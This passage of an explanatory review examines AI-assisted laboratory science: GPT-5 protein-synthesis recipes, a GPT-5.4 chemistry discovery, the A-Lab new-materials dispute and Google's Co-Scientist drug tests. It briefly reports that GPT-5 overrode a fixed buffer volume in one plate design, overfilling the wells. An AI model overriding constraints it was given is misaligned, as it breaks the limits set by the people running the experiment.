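The $422 figure comes from reactions that people prepared by hand in small tubes. Reactions get more oxygen in tubes than in plates and make more protein. In the robots' plates, the same mixture produced 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than the roughly 0.25 reported for the Stanford recipe. A slightly more expensive mixture, at $430 per gram in tubes, produced 0.72 in plates, so it is arguably the better result for an automated laboratory. Smith and colleagues took the baseline from the Stanford paper instead of making both recipes side by side, so some of the difference may come from differences between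 the laboratories rather than the recipes.

### Checks, labour and other proteins

Before a plate could run, a program checked GPT-5's design against rules for layout, controls, repeats, available reagents and permitted volumes. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed. Of the 480 plates that ran, two had fundamental flaws. In the first, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume of buffer to make room for more reagents, and the wells ended up too full. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* appears to describe the same incident, saying that the design included a negative amount of water and that technicians ran it anyway at a larger volume. In the second plate, a unit conversion mistake left only glucose and ribose in each well, and no protein formed. The team added a rule to prevent the first error. The team's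 error rate of under 1 per cent counts only designs that had already passed the program's checks.

Those rules established only that the robots could carry out a plan, not that the plan was good. In the first three rounds, the team had another language model play the part of a senior scientist and score each design. These scores were a far worse guide to a design's quality than measuring the glow. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and costs continued to fall in rounds 3 and 4, when nobody scored the designs.

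Smith and colleagues say that human intervention was mostly limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. That was still a lot of work, and their list of contributions credits eight people with making lysate, five with preparing reagents, eight with loading the robots and doing the manual experiments, and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Some people did more than one of these jobs. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the programs the robots used to run a plate.

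The result applies only partly to other proteins. The team tried one of the top mixtures, which cost $466 per gram for sfGFP, on twelve more. Six appeared on a standard gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The trial showed which proteins the mixture could make, but not whether it made them more cheaply than existing recipes. OpenAI lists this as a limitation and adds that the work needed human oversight for improving protocols and handling reagents. Both companies have an interest in the outcome. They funded the study, all its authors are current or former employees, and the recipe is now on sale.

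### A useful additive for a difficult reaction

Four months later, OpenAI reported on a chemistry project with a much looser goal, which was to improve any one of several important types of reaction. *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes OpenAI's work with the company Molecule.one, which connected GPT-5.4 to its own chemistry AI and robotic laboratory, both called Maria.

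GPT-5.4's most promising proposal concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to form the carbon–nitrogen bonds found in many medicines. The reaction works poorly with primary sulfonamides, which drug chemists value. One reason is that the other ingredient, a boronic acid, tends to break down before it can react. GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, a stable compound that chemists already used in other copper reactions.

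The laboratory tested the idea on 96 pairs of starting materials. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, report that the first round tried ten oxidants under 53 sets of conditions, or 5,088 reactions. With the amount of copper held equal, TEMPO raised the average yield from 12.2 to 19.6 per cent. It was the only oxidant to bring a clear improvement, and most of the stronger ones made things worse by destroying boronic acid. A second round of 4,992 reactions refined the conditions:

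| | Without TEMPO | With TEMPO, best conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average yield | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Reactions with a yield above 30% | 15.6% | 37.5% |

Most pairs still gave low yields, but twice as many as before reached a level that might be useful to a drug chemist.

Human chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs, and TEMPO improved the reaction for 11 of them. Four of the 14 were a favourable test, because the team had picked pairs that did well with TEMPO in the robotic screen. Eight of the other ten also improved, which is more convincing because nine of those ten involved boronic acids that the screen had never used.

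Chemists had a large part in choosing the experiment. They wrote the prompts, GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and the chemists picked four from the top of the ranking. They also gave directions, such as keeping the starting materials fixed while exploring different conditions, and corrected the experimental plans, most notably by ruling out a solvent that might have reacted with the stronger oxidants. The starting conditions came from an earlier study in which other researchers had run 3,904 of these reactions. Piotr Byrski, the head of Molecule.one, told Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, that people also wrote the manuscript. Experiments supported two of the other three proposals the chemists chose and disproved one, but nobody knows whether the thousands they did not choose would have held up.

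The novelty claim is narrow but well supported. The chemists who developed the Chan–Lam reaction had tried TEMPO and found that it occasionally worked better than oxygen from the air, and Rzymkowski and colleagues found two later studies that used it deliberately. They claim theirs is the first broad test of TEMPO in this reaction and the first evidence that it helps with primary sulfonamides. Molecule.one searched a standard chemistry database for earlier reports, and four outside chemists judged the result new enough to publish. OpenAI says the next test is whether independent laboratories can reproduce it.

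Outsiders will find it harder to check how the idea arose, because OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* is a summary of GPT-5.4's reasoning, not a full record. Byrski also told Buntz that there was no plan to release the raw data from the robotic screen.

### Optimisation or discovery

A common objection to all this work is that it is optimisation and not discovery. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Science*, argue that when an experiment fails or gives an odd result, closed-loop laboratories adjust their settings instead of revising a hypothesis. People have fixed the goal and the options beforehand, so the machine can only find the best point in a space that somebody else drew. Andrew Beam makes a related argument in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*: most Nobel-level discoveries are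 "intelligence-limited", and running more experiments would not have produced them. (Beam is chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, which builds AI for scientific reasoning.)

The objection describes the Liverpool robot accurately. It fits GPT-5 less well, because GPT-5 proposed more than 20 reagents that were not on its list, and several ended up in the best recipes. GPT-5 also offered explanations, for example that a cheap ingredient called spermidine raises the yield by stabilising RNA and the cell's protein-making machinery. In round 5, mixtures with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for those without. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures got spermidine, and those mixtures may have been better in other ways. Testing the explanation would require comparing pairs of mixtures that differ only in spermidine and directly measuring how long the RNA lasts. Smith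 and colleagues say GPT-5's explanations are plausible but need further experiments.

Molecule.one's project leader, sjastrzebski, answers this objection in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* by pointing out that GPT-5.4 had a broad goal and no fixed list of additives. The essay also gives the critics some support. GPT-5.4 at first expressed doubt that TEMPO would improve the yield, and proposed including it mainly to investigate how the reaction works. The robotic laboratory made it easy to test an unlikely idea, and the data showed that the idea was good. The essay also describes GPT-5.4's reasoning about the mechanism as sometimes unclear or simplistic. The discovery depended at least as much on the number of experiments as on the model's understanding of chemistry.

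A system with fixed options can still make discoveries. Adam chose from a fixed set of genes and reactions and found out things that nobody knew. The question the experiments are designed to answer matters more than whether the options are fixed. Xu and colleagues separate improving a property from deciding between hypotheses, because the two call for different experiments. A search for a cheap recipe can stop once it finds one, but testing an explanation of why the recipe works requires experiments whose results would differ if the explanation were wrong, even when they are expected to produce very little protein.

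By that standard, the $422 recipe is an optimum for one protein, together with some untested ideas about why it works. The TEMPO result is a discovery, because it is a general claim about a family of reactions and it held for most of the new ingredients that chemists tried afterwards. Why TEMPO works is not yet known. Rzymkowski and colleagues suspect that it protects the boronic acid, since less of the acid broke down when TEMPO was present. But the measurements would look much the same if TEMPO simply sped up the main reaction, because that would also leave less boronic acid to break down.

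## A-Lab and the dispute over its new materials

A laboratory that tries to make a material for the first time has to work out what it has made, whereas a chemist measuring the yield of a reaction already knows what the product should be. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic solids by mixing and baking powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, 2023) that it made 41 "novel compounds" out of the 58 it attempted in 17 days.

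Within days Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, disputed the claim on social media. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. *Nature* published a correction in 2026. The A-Lab team now counts 36 compounds out of 57 and no longer claims that they were new to science. The corrected article also drops the word "novel" from its title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

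### How the team chose the targets

The targets came from the Materials Project, an open database of known and predicted crystals that the Berkeley laboratory set up in 2011. It lists each crystal's energy, which researchers calculate from quantum mechanics. A compound should be stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same atoms has a lower energy.

The team started with predicted compounds that were stable or very nearly stable and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a collection of structures found by experiment. They left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and any composition that appeared in a reference handbook or in data that software had extracted from about 24,000 papers. Of the remaining 432 candidates, 146 were expected to survive contact with air. People then chose the final targets based on which ingredients they could easily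 get.

The team also checked the targets against predictions from GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a Google DeepMind system. GNoME treats a crystal as a network of neighbouring atoms and estimates its energy much faster than a full calculation. DeepMind trained it on Materials Project data and used it to filter candidate structures, according to Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI*. DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystals. It gave the Materials Project 380,000 that it expected to be stable, according to a DeepMind statement quoted in The Stack's *Scant evidence Google's AI chemistry claims were misleading*.

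Critics objected that many of these crystals were familiar structures with different elements swapped in. Google replied that this was intentional, according to 404 Media's *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI*. GNoME had only a small part in the A-Lab run, where two DeepMind researchers used its data to filter the targets. The run also had fewer than 60 targets, too few to show whether millions of predictions were right.

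### From recipe to powder

For each target, A-Lab goes through the same steps:

1. A program compares the target with the materials in 33,343 published recipes and borrows ingredients from the most similar ones. Another program picks the temperature. A-Lab starts with up to five recipes.
2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, bake them for four hours and grind the product.
3. An X-ray instrument scans the powder for eight minutes, and software estimates which compounds it contains.
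4. If the target makes up more than half of the sample, A-Lab stops. Otherwise, a third program proposes new recipes until it succeeds or runs out of options.

The program that proposes new recipes keeps a list of which pairs of ingredients have reacted and what they formed. The Bayesian optimisation that the Liverpool robot used has no such chemical knowledge. Szymanski and colleagues show how the list helped with one target, CaFe₂P₂O₉. Four recipes from the literature all produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C, and calcium phosphate and iron phosphate at 800 °C. According to the database, these two phosphates would release only 8 millielectronvolts (meV) of energy per atom in forming the target, too little to drive the reaction well.

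The program therefore tried combinations that had not yet been observed to form iron phosphate. One produced a different intermediate compound at 900 °C, which could release 77 meV per atom by reacting with calcium oxide. At 1,000 °C the target made up 75 per cent of the sample.

This part of the system improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had initially not formed at all. But 35 of the 41 claimed successes came from the recipes based on the literature, so most of A-Lab's results depended more on imitating published work than on learning from failures. Failures also helped the team find problems in the database's calculations. When the lab could not make YbMoO₄, for example, the team traced the failure to a poor setting that had made the compound look more stable than it probably is.

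### How X-rays identify a powder

The atoms in a crystal form layers that repeat at regular distances. X-rays scattered by successive layers mostly cancel out, but they reinforce one another at angles $\theta$ where

$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the X-rays and $d$ is the distance between repeating layers. The grains in a powder face in every direction, so a detector that sweeps around the sample records a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain. In a mixture, the patterns of the different compounds overlap.

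It is hard to work backwards from the peaks to the atoms, because different structures can have almost the same pattern. Chemists therefore often use a method called Rietveld refinement. They propose one or more compounds, calculate the pattern these should produce, and adjust details such as the amounts, the layer distances and the grain sizes until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

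$$R_{wp}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-c_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i^2}}$$

where $y_i$ is the measured intensity at angle $i$, $c_i$ is the calculated intensity, and $w_i$ gives more weight to the more precise readings. Refinement can only test the compounds that somebody proposes. If the right one is not among them, the method finds the best fit that the wrong ones allow.

In A-Lab, neural networks proposed the compounds and a separate AI program carried out the refinement. The team trained this program to reduce $R_{wp}$ on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, then tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. This was narrow preparation for targets that together contained 33 elements.

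### How a known oxide can pass for a new one

Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the targets. The Materials Project predicted a crystal in which magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own fixed positions. Researchers had described a material with the same proportions of magnesium, nickel and oxygen in 1992, but in that material the two metals are mixed at random.

X-ray diffraction can distinguish the two. The metal atoms lie in layers about 2.1 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In the ordered crystal, a layer that is half nickel and half magnesium alternates with a layer that is all magnesium, so the pattern repeats only every 4.2 ångströms. With X-rays of the usual wavelength, 1.54 ångströms, the formula above gives an extra peak at $2\theta = 21.1°$. In the random version, every layer is on average a quarter nickel, so the pattern repeats every 2.1 ångströms and there is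 no peak at 21.1°.

A-Lab's sample had no peak there. Its dimensions also fitted a random mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. In the sample it was 4.203, which puts the share of nickel at

$$\frac{4.214-4.203}{4.214-4.172}\approx 0.26$$

or about one metal atom in four, as the recipe intended. The sample therefore had the right composition, but it was the known material and not the predicted one.

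The mistake began before anyone heated a powder. The standard calculations need a whole atom in each position and cannot handle one that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. The Materials Project therefore contains only ordered structures. A search for compounds that are in the Materials Project but missing from the ICSD can return an ordered version of a known random mixture and label it new. When the predicted ordered structure did not fit the X-ray pattern, the team fitted a random one instead and still counted the target as made. (In this case staff had finished the job by regrinding and reheating A-Lab's product, so Mg₃NiO₄ was not one of the 41.)

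### Four kinds of error

Leeman and colleagues examined all 43 compounds that the team claimed, including two that staff had finished by hand. In seven of the 43 samples, the target made up less than half of the product. The critics sorted the problems with the other 36 into four kinds, and many compounds had more than one:

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits so badly that it is not evidence for the compound | 18 |
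| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is the predicted one, but others had already reported it | 3 |

The 24 compounds in the third row, two thirds of A-Lab's successes, were probably known disordered materials. Five of them are related to the pigment Naples yellow, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986.

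Leeman and colleagues accepted that A-Lab had probably made three of the compounds as predicted, but all three were in the literature by the time A-Lab's article appeared. One of the three, CaFe₂P₂O₉, was the only compound of the 43 in which the critics found no significant problem. Mineralogists described it in 2023 as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, but their article came out after the A-Lab team had submitted its own, so A-Lab has a reasonable claim to have made it before anyone published it.

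The critics did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from published graphs. They did not carry out a full refinement for every compound, and they do not claim that their fits are final. They also accept that other recipes might produce some of the ordered compounds. Even so, readers can see in the team's own graphs that a peak is missing, such as the one at 21.1°.

Palgrave put much of the blame on the software, telling Chemistry World (2024) that its refinement was at a "completely novice human level". People make such mistakes too. A message in The Mail Archive quotes an account of a mineral-analysis contest in which entrants got "extraordinarily bad results" by misusing the same software as others. People were also partly responsible for A-Lab's errors. When the automatic refinement fitted badly, members of the team analysed the pattern by hand and substituted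 random structures for the predicted ones. They also decided what would count as a success and what would count as new.

### Why a good fit proves little

A-Lab's software looked for the target and reported success when it found enough of it. Leeman and colleagues call this a positive testing strategy, meaning one that seeks only evidence in favour of a hypothesis. The weakness is clear from the rule for updating probabilities:

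$$\frac{P(\text{ordered}\mid\text{pattern})}{P(\text{random}\mid\text{pattern})}=\frac{P(\text{ordered})}{P(\text{random})}\times\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{ordered})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{random})}$$

The last fraction compares how well the two hypotheses predict the measurements. Another target, MgTi₂NiO₆, is an ordered version of a titanium oxide described in 2005. The ordered and random versions have peaks at the same angles, with only tiny differences in height, so the fraction is close to 1. If a chemist gave the ordered version a 10 per cent chance beforehand, an excellent fit would leave that chance at about 10 per cent. For Mg₃NiO₄, the ordered version should produce a peak at 21.1° and the random version should not, so the absence of that peak almost rules out the ordered version.

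A better test is therefore to list everything the sample might plausibly contain, including known compounds and leftover ingredients, and check whether the target explains the pattern better than these alternatives do. Leeman and colleagues did this for a sample that was supposed to be Ba₂ZrSnO₆. The target left several peaks unexplained, but two of the starting ingredients and two known compounds accounted for all the obvious peaks.

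A single mismatch score can't replace this comparison. A slightly wrong shape for a tall peak may raise $R_{wp}$ as much as a missing small peak does, but the wrong shape may be harmless, while the missing peak may mean the whole structure is wrong.

### The replies and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab group with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He also published more data, which VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes as evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients. That evidence could not resolve the most common criticism, because the ordered and random versions of a compound contain the same ingredients.

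For the 2026 correction, the team re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers for *Nature* assessed the work. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues now uphold 36 of 40 reported successes and call the other four inconclusive, because X-rays alone cannot distinguish the targets from known compounds. They removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ from the study because it had been in the training data by mistake.

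In the new analysis, the team checked whether known compounds could explain each pattern, as the critics had asked, and reports that in all 36 cases the fit was satisfactory only with the target included. However, in the corrected article, a target counts as made whether the product is ordered or partly disordered. Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that staff finished by hand, still counts under this definition.

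The authors also write that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They did define the targets in the original article as new to the lab, meaning absent from the data behind its recipes. But in the same sentence they wrote that 52 of the 58 had "no previous synthesis reports" as far as they knew, which most readers would take to mean new to science. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related material for 44 of the 57 targets.

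This list also changes what the success rate means, because it suggests that A-Lab was much better at making relatives of known materials than at making something nobody had reported. Only six of the 44 targets with earlier reports appear in the supplement's list of failures, compared with nine of the 13 targets without any. The numbers are small, though, and some materials may be missing from the literature because they are hard to make.

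The other four targets without earlier reports were the best remaining candidates for discoveries, but the evidence for them is weak. Leeman and colleagues found the fits for three too poor to prove anything. The fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, has almost the same X-ray pattern as a known nickel compound, so the data could not confirm that the sample's crystals contained calcium.

### What the two sides still disagree about

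The team and its critics now agree that the article did not show 41 materials new to science. They still count the results of the run very differently:

| What counts as a success | Number |
|---|---|
| The target is in the sample, by A-Lab's original analysis | 41 of 58 |
| The pattern fits only with the target, ordered or partly disordered (Szymanski and colleagues, corrected) | 36 of 57 |
| The lab made the compound as predicted (Leeman and colleagues) | 3 of 58 |
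| The lab made it as predicted, and nobody had published it before the article appeared (Leeman and colleagues) | 0 of 58 |

Much of the gap between 36 and 3 comes from disorder. The A-Lab team argues that its definition is common in research that starts from computer predictions, since the calculations cannot represent partial atoms. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The team's definition is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a given composition, but not for claiming a discovery when the target differs from a known material only in how its atoms are ordered.

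They also disagree about the quality of the evidence. The critics wrote in 2024 that the data for at least 40 of the 43 compounds could equally support the conclusion that A-Lab had not made them. The team's re-analysis reaches the opposite conclusion for most of them. Some cases would need other measurements. Neutron beams, for example, can distinguish some metals that look nearly identical in X-ray measurements.

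The team still presents the success rate as evidence that calculations can identify materials that can be made, but this evidence is weak because chemists had already made most of these materials or close relatives of them. The rate is stronger evidence of A-Lab's ability to find a workable recipe without having seen the earlier reports.

There is no agreed standard for how different a material must be to count as new. Potassium can replace any share of the sodium in salt, for instance, and chemists may disagree about whether salts with 10 per cent and 20 per cent of the sodium replaced are different materials. Leeman and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims a new material to state how it differs from known ones and provide evidence of the difference. Other AI-assisted searches have claimed far fewer new materials than A-Lab. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute and elsewhere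 described a single compound in *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide*, and Helix (2026) reports that a collaboration led from Singapore found two new crystals of the same class in 2025.

### A-Lab in 2026

By late 2024, A-Lab had added an automated electron microscope since its original run and could make and examine a compound in 10 to 20 hours, according to Ceder (2024), in *Scientific Workflows and Autonomous Analysis in Solid-State Synthesis with A-Lab*. With a suitable detector, such a microscope can measure the composition of individual grains, which would help to reveal a mixture of known compounds. This measurement would not show whether the atoms in a grain are ordered, because the ordered and disordered versions have the same composition.

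The lab runs through the night, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. According to Scientific American, the robots can't always recover by themselves when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student then receives an alert, logs in from bed, looks through the lab's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Over an earlier 18-month period, A-Lab processed 2,455 samples, and faults interrupted about 3.9 per cent of its tasks on average. Nearly nine in ten faults were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, and the task stopped until a person stepped in. People also refill the powders.

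People still set the direction of research, decide what to test, and improve the machines. According to the magazine, the lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Leeman and colleagues had warned that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to identify its products. A-Lab's speed will therefore be fully useful only if its software becomes reliable at identifying what the lab has made.

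## Co-Scientist and Robin, which draw drug hypotheses from the literature

A-Lab took its targets from a database of calculated energies. Two systems described in *Nature* on 19 May 2026 take their ideas from the research literature instead. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes and ranks hypotheses. *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robin, which also analyses the results of the experiments that test its hypotheses. Robin comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco.

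Both teams mainly worked on drug repurposing, finding new uses for existing drugs. The task suits a system that reads, because the facts linking a drug to a disease may be scattered across papers that no one person has read together. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* article, gives the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Biologists understood its molecular action by 2010, but researchers needed another ten years and a large screen of compounds to discover that it protects hearing, although this effect follows directly from that action.

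### How Co-Scientist produces a ranked list

A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, background papers or ideas. Several agents then work on it. Each runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 and has its own instructions:

1. The Generation agent searches the web for papers and drafts hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
2. The Reflection agent reviews each draft as a journal's referee would. It looks for earlier publications of the idea, and breaks the idea into assumptions that it checks one by one.
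3. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time and gives each a rating.
4. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or deliberately departing from the best ones. The originals stay in the competition, so a bad rewrite can't displace a good idea.
5. The Meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

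Gemini itself does not change during this process. Any improvement comes from more attempts and better instructions.

The literature search in the second step helps the Reflection agent recognize ideas that are not new. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas from published papers, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 on average without the search and 2.38 with it. But Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it may still treat an idea as new if the earlier work is behind a paywall.

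### How one comparison changes a rating

The Ranking agent uses the Elo system, which chess players use to rate one another. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. In the standard version of Elo, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B depends on the gap between their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After the comparison, A's rating becomes

$$R_A' = R_A+K\,(S_A-E_A)$$

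where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose $K$ is 32, a common choice in chess, and a new hypothesis rated 1200 meets an established one rated 1400. Its expected score is 0.24. If it wins, it gains 24 points and the other hypothesis loses 24, which leaves them at 1224 and 1376. If it loses, it drops only 8 points, because the system expected that result.

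Gemini picks the winner from each pair of hypotheses. It simulates a debate of several turns for highly rated hypotheses and makes a single quick comparison for the rest. When the team tried a simpler prompt in place of the debate, Gemini tended to favour whichever hypothesis was presented second, a bias that the debate almost removed.

Other biases could remain. If Gemini always preferred the more detailed of two hypotheses, the ratings would look consistent, but the most detailed hypotheses would rank highest whether or not they were true.

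### Whether the ratings track the truth

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses rose steadily as it used more computing time. This shows only that Gemini rated later hypotheses higher than earlier ones. To check the ratings independently, Gottweis and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time, so the ratings partly reflect correctness on questions with known answers.

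Judging a research hypothesis is harder. In a test closer to real research, Co-Scientist had to rediscover the ideas in recent biology papers without access to them. The team then measured how often the Reflection agent's reviews would score a correct hypothesis above an incorrect one. The figure was 52 per cent for ordinary reviews and 60 per cent for reviews that used the Meta-review agent's advice, while tossing a coin would achieve 50. (These figures are for the reviews, not the tournament.)

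Human experts slightly preferred Co-Scientist's proposals to those of three other AI systems. They ranked the proposals on 11 problems they had set themselves, without knowing which system had written each one. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and four equally good systems would each average 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues accept that the test was too small for firm conclusions. In a separate exercise, nine cancer doctors gave high marks to 78 of Co-Scientist's drug repurposing proposals, but a clinician had already removed the implausible ones.

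### Testing drugs on leukaemia cells

The laboratory tests are better evidence. The first concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. People gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, and it scored drug-cancer pairs from 1 to 5. The team kept pairs that scored at least 4 and whose drug targeted a gene that, according to a public database, the cancer cells almost certainly needed. This filter did not exclude genes that every cell needs, so a drug that would poison healthy cells could also pass.

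Oncologists then chose five of the 30 top candidates for leukaemia. In the laboratory, three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug, which halved survival at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. Binimetinib had shown little benefit in an earlier trial in leukaemia patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested trying it in patients who had not yet had any treatment.

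The team next asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three of the proposals, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It blocks a protein that other researchers had already studied in this leukaemia, as Co-Scientist itself pointed out when it rated the idea's novelty as moderate. The results varied greatly between cell lines:

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration that halves survival |
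|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
| TK6 (not leukaemia, used as a control) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells. But two of the leukaemia lines survived doses that would have killed most of the control cells. The team suggests that KIRA6 works best on leukaemias made up of primitive, stem-like cells. That may be right, but the team proposed it after seeing the results, and it depends mainly on one cell line.

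Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations, which the team tested on two cell lines to see whether the drugs worked better together than their separate effects would predict. Five combinations did so in MOLM-13 and three in KG-1a, but only two in both.

Four of the eight single drugs worked. It is hard to say whether that is a good result, because the list contained many cancer drugs, some of which would harm leukaemia cells however they were chosen. The team also did not test any drugs that Co-Scientist had ranked low. Testing some would have been the most direct way to find out whether the ranking helped. According to a figure caption in the *Nature* article, laboratory experiments verified all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, but the article's own results contradict this.

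The saving in expert time is clearer. For the drug combinations, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the prompt and about three hours reviewing the output. People then did all the laboratory work.

### A liver test with a human competitor

The study of liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage, did compare Co-Scientist's choice of drug targets with a scientist's. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes contribute to the disease. Epigenomic changes are chemical changes that affect which genes a cell uses without altering the genes themselves. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* that the system suggested blocking three kinds of protein (HDACs, BRD4 and DNMT1). Peltz chose two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, after reading the literature.

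The laboratory tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. The signalling protein TGFβ made the organoids form scar tissue, and the cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars, glowed under a microscope. The drugs against HDACs and BRD4 prevented scarring without poisoning the tissue. Neither the DNMT1 drug, which was toxic, nor the drugs against Peltz's two targets helped.

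Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did, but this is a very small sample. If two of the five targets were going to work and the targets had been assigned at random, Co-Scientist would have received both working targets 30% of the time. The comparison also included only one scientist. Peltz had picked EZH2 partly because blocking it reduced scarring in mice, so his failure may reflect a difference between mice and organoids more than a worse reading of the literature.

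The HDAC drug was vorinostat, which American regulators have approved to treat a cancer. The review *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option* describes a 2021 study in which vorinostat had already reduced the activity of collagen genes in human liver cells. Guan and colleagues added evidence from organoids, a more realistic model containing several kinds of liver cell. However, the organoids received the drug at the same time as the TGFβ, so the experiment tested whether vorinostat prevents scars from forming, whereas many patients already have them.

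### The Imperial College case

The best-known test of Co-Scientist was about bacterial DNA, not drugs. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, typically have a head that holds DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can enter. cf-PICIs are pieces of bacterial DNA that make their own heads and spread with the help of phages. They can carry genes that make bacteria more dangerous or resistant to antibiotics.

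José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had got into different species of bacteria. They found that cf-PICIs can use tails from different phages, which let them enter different hosts. Before publishing this, they put the question to Co-Scientist. Two days later, it gave as its top-ranked hypothesis that cf-PICIs interact with various phage tails to enter a wider range of bacteria. According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, the mechanism had taken human scientists years to work out.

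The test was well designed in one respect, since Co-Scientist could not have copied the answer from the team's paper, which had not yet appeared, and the team could check Co-Scientist's response immediately.

The obvious objection is that the main clues were already in print. Fillol-Salom, Martínez-Rubio, Penadés and colleagues showed in *Phage-inducible chromosomal islands are ubiquitous within the bacterial universe* (2018) that the wider family of such elements is common in many bacteria and travels in phage-like particles. A 2019 article, *Hijacking the Hijackers*, noted that these elements can move between genera (groups of related species). In 2023, Penadés's group reported in *Cell Host & Microbe* that cf-PICIs make their own heads and take only the tails from phages. Anyone who knew this, and knew that tails determine the host, needed only one more inference to reach the answer.

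Penadés largely accepted the point. He told *New Scientist* in 2025 that everything had already been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together. This is a fair reply, since Co-Scientist is meant to combine scattered facts, and the step was not obvious enough for anyone to have published it. Still, the case is evidence of good synthesis rather than a wholly new idea.

Comparing two days with several years is more misleading, because the team's years included the experiments that showed the explanation to be true. Co-Scientist did none of these, and the team would still have had to do them if it had started with Co-Scientist's hypothesis. The team also knew that its question had a good answer, which an ordinary user can't know.

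### How Robin reads papers and analyses data

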